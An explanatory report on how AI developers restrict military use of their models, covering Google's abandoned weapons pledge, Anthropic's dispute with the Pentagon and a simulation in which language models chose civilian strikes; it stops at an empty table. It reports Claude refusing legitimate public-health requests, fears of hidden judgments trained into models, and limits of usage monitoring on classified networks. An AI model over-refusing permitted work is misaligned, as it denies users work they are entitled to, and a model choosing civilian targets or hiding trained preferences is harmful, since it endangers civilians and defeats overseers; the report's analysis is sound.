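# AI developers and military use: voluntary commitments, outside scrutiny and formal rules

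## How AI developers can limit military use of their systems

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies, and some of those companies try to restrict how the buyers use it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build AI models, while Microsoft and Amazon, among others, rent out the computing services that models run on. Both kinds of company count as developers here. Most of the restrictions are voluntary commitments, meaning limits that developers adopt without a law requiring them. Developers write them into public principles, usage policies (the terms that tell customers what they may not do) or contracts. Many of the best-documented disputes involve the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Whether such a limit is adequate depends a good deal on what soldiers and analysts use the system for.

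### From paperwork to weapons

Militaries use AI partly for work that any large organisation does, such as drafting documents or forecasting when a vehicle will need repair. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists maintenance, logistics and disaster relief alongside target recognition and nuclear command and control. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI adds cyber operations, surveillance and intelligence analysis.

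Autonomous weapons are at the far end of the range. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human intervention. They predate the current debate. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security.

Decision-support systems fall between paperwork and autonomous weapons. They rank, suggest or summarise targets or options for a human who then decides. They combine satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and mobile phone signals, according to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025. Officers can use the output to decide whom or what to attack, or whom to detain and for how long. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026,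 an American army corps used the Pentagon's Maven Smart System to match, with twenty people, a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war.

The research institute SIPRI (2025) distinguished autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by their place in the targeting cycle, the sequence of steps from choosing objectives to assessing the damage. Autonomous weapons act only during a mission, while decision-support systems contribute at several stages. SIPRI added that the distinction can blur in practice, but it still matters a great deal for rules. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support.

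Decision support is ethically harder than the uses at either end of the range. A spare-parts forecast is easy to approve. An autonomous weapon raises grave objections, but the reason for them is clear, since a machine picks the target. With decision support, a person formally makes every decision, so the usual rules appear to hold. How much that person really decides depends on the time available, the other information they have and the habits of their unit, none of which appears in a product description.

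International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, makes the commander responsible for distinguishing civilians from fighters and avoiding disproportionate harm. The ICRC warns that a commander who relies on the software alone becomes a "human rubber stamp". The usual cause is automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which stress makes worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites the speed of operations as another cause, since short decision windows leave a supervisor little chance to do anything but agree. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states may also come to accept a statistical output in place of a legal assessment, which would gradually lower the standard of civilian protection.

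There is modest evidence against the view that soldiers simply obey a screen. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, sort aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. They did so in 6.5% of cases, compared with 11.6% for 702 young people with some university education from nine countries. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, which suggests they were somewhat selective about whom they trusted. However, they were earning bonus points on a course, and no lives were at stake. Earlier research cited in the study also found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose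 accuracy varies, so better software will not remove the problem.

People can also die when a crew rejects a system's correct output. In 1988 the combat system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down. The ICRC accepts that careful use of decision support can reduce civilian harm, for instance by tracking civilians' locations. A developer that bans all military decision support may therefore be giving up something of moral value, unlike one that bans, say, chemical weapons.

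### Where a developer can set a limit

The most direct way for AI developers to limit military use is to refuse to sell to the military. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that some AI experts have committed never to work for the Pentagon because they believe AI research should not serve war or surveillance. Its survey of company leaders also points to the Pentagon's contracting methods as a significant reason for staying away, so companies that don't sell to the Pentagon are not always acting on moral grounds. Developers also have a legal reason for caution, because the ICRC notes that a technology company's infrastructure can lose its civilian protection and become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to one side's military action.

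Refusal is weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The Chinese developer DeepSeek restricts military use in its licence, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). But once an army has downloaded the weights to its own machines, DeepSeek has no practical way of knowing whether the army respects the licence.

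A developer can also train a model to decline certain requests. This limit applies on any network where the model runs, and it works without anyone monitoring use. But it is crude, and can block legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency with good reasons to ask about pathogens, and Anthropic had to help resolve the problem. A model may also comply with forbidden requests, which is harder to fix because it often cannot tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. A request to summarise a batch of phone records looks much the same whether the purpose is to find a hostage or to monitor a population. Developers may also leave the training out. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic told *Time* magazine that models for the US military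 "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", its document on how Claude should behave.

Developers can also monitor how their models are used. When a developer runs a model on its own service, every request passes through its systems, where software can score requests for risk and block some of them. This can catch patterns that the model would miss when deciding whether to refuse a single request, such as thousands of similar queries about named individuals. Monitoring requires a connection between the developer and the user.

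Usage policies and contracts both rely on the customer's promise to follow them. A developer can usually rewrite its usage policy alone, while a contract is negotiated with one buyer and may permit uses that are forbidden to ordinary customers. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, calls the policies vague and often changed, and thinks the vagueness preserves flexibility for the company's leaders. Contracts can be firmer, but the Pentagon has pressed for an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the military use a system for anything the law allows, regardless of the developer's own restrictions.

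| Limit | Who can see a breach | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | The developer, if resellers disclose their customers; no outsider, for downloaded weights | The developer, before delivery |
| Training | The user who receives an answer that the model should have refused | Whoever can retrain or replace the model |
| Monitoring and blocking | Whoever runs the service and can read its records | Whoever runs the service, if the software can block requests |
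| Usage policy | The customer, and perhaps a reseller | The developer, if it can suspend access; otherwise the customer |
| Contract | The customer, and the developer if someone tells it | A court, or the developer by ending supply |

### Classified networks and resellers

Developers have less control than the table suggests, because much sensitive military work happens on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet and admit only people with security clearance. Developers often reach these networks through another company. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon began using Claude in late 2024 through an arrangement with Palantir, a US company that makes data software for armed forces and intelligence agencies, and that a direct contract followed in July 2025. Amazon was also involved, since the November 2024 announcement cited in *Preserving Decision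 Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) concerned Claude models on its cloud service. In such an arrangement, a soldier uses Claude through Palantir, on Amazon's servers and under the Pentagon's rules.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes what control a developer keeps after delivering a model. Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it hands the model over to the Pentagon or a main contractor. It cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one. The safeguards in this deployment send Anthropic no information, and the judge described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

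Armed forces have good reason to want this isolation, since a supplier that can switch off a model could do so during a battle. But it means the developer relies on others to report a breach. The customer may not want to report one, and a reseller has a business relationship to protect. Shoker describes several layers of secrecy: the model's workings are opaque, defence agencies conceal their operations by policy, and much of what happens in a war zone is hidden.

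### Outside scrutiny and formal rules

Many other groups can put pressure on both AI developers and the military. Ethicists advise companies or criticise them in print, employees protest, journalists report, shareholders propose resolutions, religious bodies teach believers what they may help to build, and companies and campaigners go to court. These forms of scrutiny differ in what they can reveal or change. An adviser may see confidential plans but be unable to publish them. Shareholders can put a question to every owner of the company, though the vote seldom binds the board. Moral teachers can shape an engineer's conscience without access to secrets. A lawsuit can make internal documents and sworn evidence public, and one put the technical facts about Anthropic's lack of access on the public record.

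Formal rules apply whether or not a developer agrees with them. A defence ministry issues military directives to its own personnel and can rewrite them. Legislatures pass statutes, which courts can enforce, and treaties bind the states that join them. Even specialists misremember what the existing rules require. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite an American requirement for a human "in the loop" to approve each attack, when no such requirement exists.

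### Six tests of adequacy

Suppose a contract contains the clause "no use in autonomous weapons", and the customer then installs the developer's model in a drone. The drone proposes a target, and an operator has ten seconds to object. Six tests help to show how effective the clause is.

*Scope* is whether a limit covers the hard uses. The clause may cover this drone, but it doesn't cover a decision-support system that compiled a list of targets the week before, even if an officer approved each name in ten seconds. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar (2026) objects to such limits because they seem to make a human's mere presence the central safeguard.

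*Clarity* is whether two honest readers would agree on what the clause forbids, and here they might not. If the drone fires unless the operator stops it, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes it as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. If the operator must select the target before the drone can fire, it is only semi-autonomous. The same aircraft can work either way. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, whose maker advertised an operator who supervises and can intervene, while the maker's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must decide on each attack. The words "use in" are also unclear, because a model on a distant server that assigns targets to the drone is arguably not in the weapon at all. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such software should itself count as an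 autonomous weapon when it can select and engage targets without an operator.

The third test is whether breaches would be visible. To detect one, someone would have to know how the drone is set and how often operators object. A thousand proposals without one objection would suggest that the ten seconds they are given to object are a formality. The ICRC recommends reviews after each operation that examine how users responded to the software. These reviews would produce the evidence, but the military would hold it, and on a classified network the developer would see none of it.

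*Enforcement* is the response to a known breach. The developer could sue or withhold the next version of the model, but it could not ground a drone that uses the current one, and a court would take months to review a decision that an operator made in seconds. An officer with authority to suspend the system could act at once, so enforcement inside the armed force may be more effective than any remedy available to the developer.

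*Durability* is whether the limit holds under pressure, such as when a rival offers a similar model without the clause or the customer threatens to cut the developer off from all government work. Durability also depends on the developer's reasons for the clause. If the only argument is that present models are too unreliable to choose targets, the case for the clause weakens as models improve, whereas an objection to machines choosing whom to kill applies even if the models are reliable.

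The last test is *legitimacy*, or who had a say. Executives, officials and lawyers wrote the invented clause. No legislature voted on it, and nobody consulted the people who live where the drone operates. Shoker argues that the public need not accept an ethical threshold set by private companies on matters of life and death. This objection applies whether a company constrains an elected government by forbidding a lawful use or quietly permits a disputed one, which helps to settle a question the legislature may never have debated.

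## Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew the promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. No law or contract prevented either change, so the case is mainly a test of whether a voluntary pledge lasts.

### Project Maven and the protest

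The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into intelligence work, starting with drone video. By that December, people had labelled objects in about 150,000 still images, which engineers used to train software to find similar objects in new footage. Google supplied AI technology under a contract worth around $9 million, a small sum for a company of its size. Maven's leaders presented the project as a way to help people make decisions.

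Many Google employees objected anyway, arguing that AI should not be used in weapons. The military used the software's analysis to choose targets, so an engineer who helped it recognise trucks might be contributing to a strike on one, even though the software itself did not fire weapons. Maven's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, had said that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

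In April 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). The Next Web puts the number of signatures at roughly 4,000. About a week before Google published its pledge, its cloud chief, Diane Greene, reportedly told staff that the company would stop providing the technology (Business Insider, *Google just released a set of ethical principles*). Google let the contract expire rather than cancel it. Palantir took over the work, and a later version of Maven helped American forces choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

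### What Google promised

Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018. They contained seven general objectives and a list of applications Google would not "design or deploy". The list included weapons and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also included technology that gathers or uses information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

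The weapons wording clearly ruled out a missile guidance system, but it is less clear whether it ruled out Maven, the project that had prompted it. The main purpose of software that labels vehicles in drone footage is analysis, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many steps one counts between labeling a vehicle and firing a missile at it. The surveillance wording depended on norms that Google did not identify.

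Google also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. When judging any use, it would consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or a custom one. This left considerable room for cloud computing, which a customer can use for payroll or for intelligence. Google judged its own compliance. It had announced an outside ethics council in 2019 but dissolved it soon afterward.

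The pledge did not stop Google from taking on two large government cloud contracts. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to Israel's public bodies. Its terms forbid either company to shut down the services or deny them to particular government entities, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). If so, Google gave up in advance its strongest remedy against a customer that used its services in ways the principles forbade. Google has said that the work is not directed at sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence, but *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Nimbus supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. In December 2022 Google also won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon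 cloud contract, The Next Web reports.

### The 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles. It replaced the earlier text with three broad commitments to innovation, responsible development and collaboration. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) compared the new page with screenshots of the old one.

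Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior colleague, explained the change in Google's post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also described a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win, and called on companies and governments to build AI that "supports national security". The post did not mention the promises Google had dropped. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

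The first of these reasons is weak, because Google could still have refused to design weapons even though it is hard to police every use of a general-purpose model. Competition explains the change better, since a company that wants to help democracies win a technological race can't easily refuse to work with their armies.

Google kept a commitment to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also still goes ahead with work if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, a test that the 2018 text had included alongside outright refusals. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over its military work, argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that a promise to decide case by case is not a principle, because nobody can violate it.

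Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had left Google in 2023, all condemned the revision, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By Turner's account, Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on a promise that its AI would never serve military purposes, and in 2018 Hassabis and DeepMind signed a separate public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis later told employees that Google's principles had not changed. On his last day, Turner pointed out in a staff discussion channel that this could not be true, and many colleagues there said they were disappointed.

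### Gemini on military networks

In July 2025 Google was one of four developers that won prototype contracts from the Pentagon. That December Google Cloud (2025) announced that Gemini would be the first AI system on GenAI.mil, a platform for the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff. The platform handles unclassified work, and most of the examples in the announcement, such as summarising policy handbooks, would not have conflicted with the 2018 principles. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the software would help the military analyse video and imagery quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025), and this was the task Google had given up in 2018.

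Google still turned some work down. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, after the Pentagon had chosen its proposal to advance. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

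The classified agreement followed on 27 April. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to the model. The Information, a technology news site, obtained some of the terms, which allow use for "any lawful government purpose", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). ClearanceJobs quotes the parties as agreeing that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons and target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google gets no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operations. Google must also adjust its safety settings at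 the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

These terms are much weaker than the 2018 pledge. Google could keep that pledge by controlling its own conduct, but the 2026 clause describes how the customer should behave, on networks where Google may see little of what the customer does. The clause leaves "appropriate" undefined and mentions only domestic surveillance, a limit the 2018 pledge did not have. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI interprets the contract as letting the government do whatever it wants within the law and requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that gets in the way. He thought OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a firmer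 guarantee against some domestic surveillance, but cautioned that the contract's unpublished parts might undermine that guarantee.

Google called API access to its commercial models "a responsible approach to supporting national security". It also said it was proud to belong to a broad consortium of suppliers. The consortium was broad. On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies, including Google, that would supply AI for classified networks for "lawful operational use". With so many suppliers, the Pentagon would have lost little if Google had refused. Anthropic refused such terms, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

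### The employees' response

Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. He judged that Google would ignore another mass petition but might listen to someone who was hard to replace, so he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules that would have allowed uses such as missile defence but ruled out targeting without human control. Hassabis referred the draft to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Dean signed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but Turner saw no sign that Dean had used his position to change Google's contract.

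More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, wrote to Pichai on the day Google signed, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google could be sure of avoiding association with such harms only if it rejected all classified work. By early May about a thousand had signed, a quarter of the 2018 figure. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. A current researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

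Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October over the company's contracts with the American and Israeli governments. Dean announced in August that he was leaving to found a company. Turner credits him with honouring his pledge, but concedes that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon.

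Staff at Google DeepMind in London have tried to form a union. In a vote among existing members of the Communication Workers Union, 98% supported the move, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google pointed out that the wider workforce had not voted. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that on 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body. The talks did not satisfy the organisers, and on 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout.

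*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately. If Google agreed, it could not withdraw that right as easily as it had edited its principles. But the company says the unions have asked to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. A right to refuse military work goes well beyond those subjects, so winning the ballot would not be enough to secure it.

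### Did the pledge restrain Google?

Google could withdraw the pledge easily. It needed nobody's consent, faced no penalty and within fifteen months of withdrawing had signed a classified agreement that gives it no veto. This does not show that the pledge had no effect while it stood, because a company can keep a promise for years even if it is free to break it.

The rival reading is that the pledge restrained Google for six years and eight months, at a real cost. The best evidence is that in 2018 Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Turner attributes that decision to the principles. Google said at the time that it could not be sure the work would fit them, but also that it lacked some of the required government certifications. It also might not have won the contract.

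Google's other two well-known refusals are weaker evidence for this reading because the pledge was not in force at the time of either. Google decided to leave Maven before it published the principles, and it left the drone contest a year after removing the weapons clause. Pressure from employees explains the first decision, and an internal review may explain the second. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner reproduces, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after the 2018 protests. That hesitation was a lasting commercial cost, but it came more from the protests than from the principles published afterward.

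The pledge was also in force when it was easiest to keep. For much of that time, Google had no general-purpose model that an army would have wanted for planning or intelligence, and it could sell cloud services that the weapons clause didn't cover. Google had dropped the clause by the time the Pentagon began buying such models in quantity. Calling the pledge "worthless" is still too strong if the principles contributed even partly to the decision on the $10 billion bid, but one bid is weak evidence that the pledge restrained Google for nearly seven years.

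Google's internal review records could largely settle whether the pledge restrained the company. They would show which military proposals Google rejected between June 2018 and February 2025, what those proposals were worth, and whether reviewers cited the weapons clause. If Google rejected profitable projects because of the clause and accepted similar ones after the revision, the pledge had a real effect. If it rejected almost nothing, or kept rejecting the same kinds of work at the same rate after the clause was removed, something else was restraining it, perhaps its employees or its reviewers' habits. Pentagon bidding records would provide a partial check, since they could reveal contracts that Google's rivals bid for and Google did not.

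## Anthropic's two restrictions and the break with the Pentagon

Unlike Google, which gave up its weapons pledge and kept its military customers, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop two restrictions on its model Claude and lost its business with the Pentagon. Much of what the public knows about the break comes from the lawsuit that followed. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, and her order begins with a long account of undisputed facts.

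### Safeguards on Claude and Claude Gov

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene as it happens, and a usage policy that prohibits applications Claude is not ready for.

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. Only some of the protections on Anthropic's commercial models carried over. The monitoring software on Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score but could not block them or change how the model behaved, and Anthropic could not read the scores. A forbidden request might therefore get a high score and still receive an answer, unless the model itself declined. The remaining safeguard was the usage policy, a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could neither enforce technically nor check.

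The Pentagon was content with this arrangement at first. Its counterintelligence and security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025, with both restrictions already in force, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial policy. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

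These restrictions still allowed a great deal. They did not cover decision support, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that any use of Claude in the strike on a school in Minab would not have broken them. The surveillance restriction protected only Americans.

Amodei (2026) explained his reasons publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. His main reason for the restriction on autonomous weapons was that today's AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

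Amodei's argument about surveillance was mostly about democratic values. American agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model can automatically combine them into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population. Amodei thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law gives little protection, so an "any lawful use" clause could not satisfy him. He also had a smaller worry about reliability, and told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

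Anthropic's weapons restriction looks temporary as Amodei explained it in February, because better models would weaken the argument for it. They would strengthen the argument for restricting surveillance, since a more capable Claude would make surveillance more effective. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on both subjects to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". That concern is about who commands the weapons, so greater accuracy would not resolve it, but he did not repeat it when he explained the refusal.

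### From the January memorandum to the March designation

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but would not drop two of them. From 4 December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

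On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into a general rule, writing in the Department of War's (2026) new AI strategy that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This conflicted with Anthropic's request that the Pentagon wait until a technology was reliable.

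Amodei replied to Michael at length on 15 January. He wrote that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on what it knew about how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

A dispute over Venezuela made matters worse. Axios reported in February that the Pentagon had used Claude in the American operation there. Michael later complained that during active military operations, Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of their technology that their contract clearly allowed. Lin's order does not name the operation, but it was probably the one in Venezuela. According to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use,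 and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the break that the company did not object to it.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that his other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from national security systems. Or he might obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

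Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred to. In the same week Anthropic loosened its general safety pledge, which covered when it would develop and release more powerful models, not how the military could use them. Because Anthropic kept its restrictions on two military uses while loosening a different commitment, the refusal does not show on its own that the company's voluntary commitments are durable.

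At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks, as Scientific American reported.

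The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it applied only where they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. Michael had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security in a memorandum on 2 March, but negotiations continued. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

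Anthropic sued on 9 March. It told the court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm, and that the full set of penalties could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Some employees of its competitors supported it, including Google's Jeff Dean. A group of Catholic scholars filed an amicus brief, as did 38 employees of major AI companies, who argued that the government's actions would discourage open debate among the people who best understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. As Lin described it, the employees' argument was about the freedom to discuss risks, so one could accept it without agreeing with where Anthropic had set its two restrictions.

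### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials decide how the country fights. Congress writes the laws on surveillance and armed force, and commanders answer to civilians who can be dismissed or voted out, while Amodei was never elected. If the law lets agencies buy too much data about Americans, Congress can change it, and a company that writes the missing rule into a contract is making public policy without a vote. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche, who wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

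The argument is also practical, because an armed force plans around its tools and needs to know in advance that they will work for any lawful order. An officer facing incoming missiles, for example, has no time to call the supplier first. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a mission-critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Michael said in a declaration to the court that Anthropic's leaders had told a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines.

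Michael added that nobody can fully inspect a model, so a hostile supplier might hide biases in it. The government later told the court that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral judgments into a future version of its model. On this view, the two restrictions were a warning that the company could refuse a third use once the military depended on it, possibly without announcing the refusal.

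The democratic argument is serious, and Amodei conceded much of it. He wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and was free to choose suppliers who shared its views, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But a supplier that declines to provide a product for one purpose is not vetoing that purpose if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth said he could. The argument was stronger in February than it is now because the Pentagon then relied on a single model, which Michael has since called the Pentagon's own mistake. The argument would become stronger again if every capable developer imposed the same restriction, because together they could stop the military from doing something Congress allows.

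The court record gives less support to the practical complaints. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The telephone call Michael described was a poor way to relax a restriction in an emergency, but it was a way. As for hidden biases, the Pentagon and its cloud contractors test each new model before they deploy it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other equally opaque models.

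The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on its plans. The Pentagon's best reply is that neither restriction has clear limits. An analyst searching a large set of phone records for a spy could reasonably wonder whether that counts as mass surveillance, and might drop a lawful search to be safe. More precise drafting could have fixed much of this, and the two sides were still exchanging drafts after the designation.

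### How strong is the reliability claim?

Neither side published a test of Claude controlling a weapon. Anthropic based its view on its own training and testing of the model. The nearest outside evidence is *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), which tested other companies' models in a simulation.

Drinkall had language models play the governments of six invented nations in an air war. One model ran all six in each simulation, which lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a nation chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The menu had 15 strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets (those that serve both civilians and armies, such as railway stations and power facilities) and five on purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. International humanitarian law forbids deliberate attacks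 on civilian targets, but an attack on a dual-use target may be lawful, depending on the military gain and the expected harm.

Drinkall ran each of three models 30 times, for 90 runs in all.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
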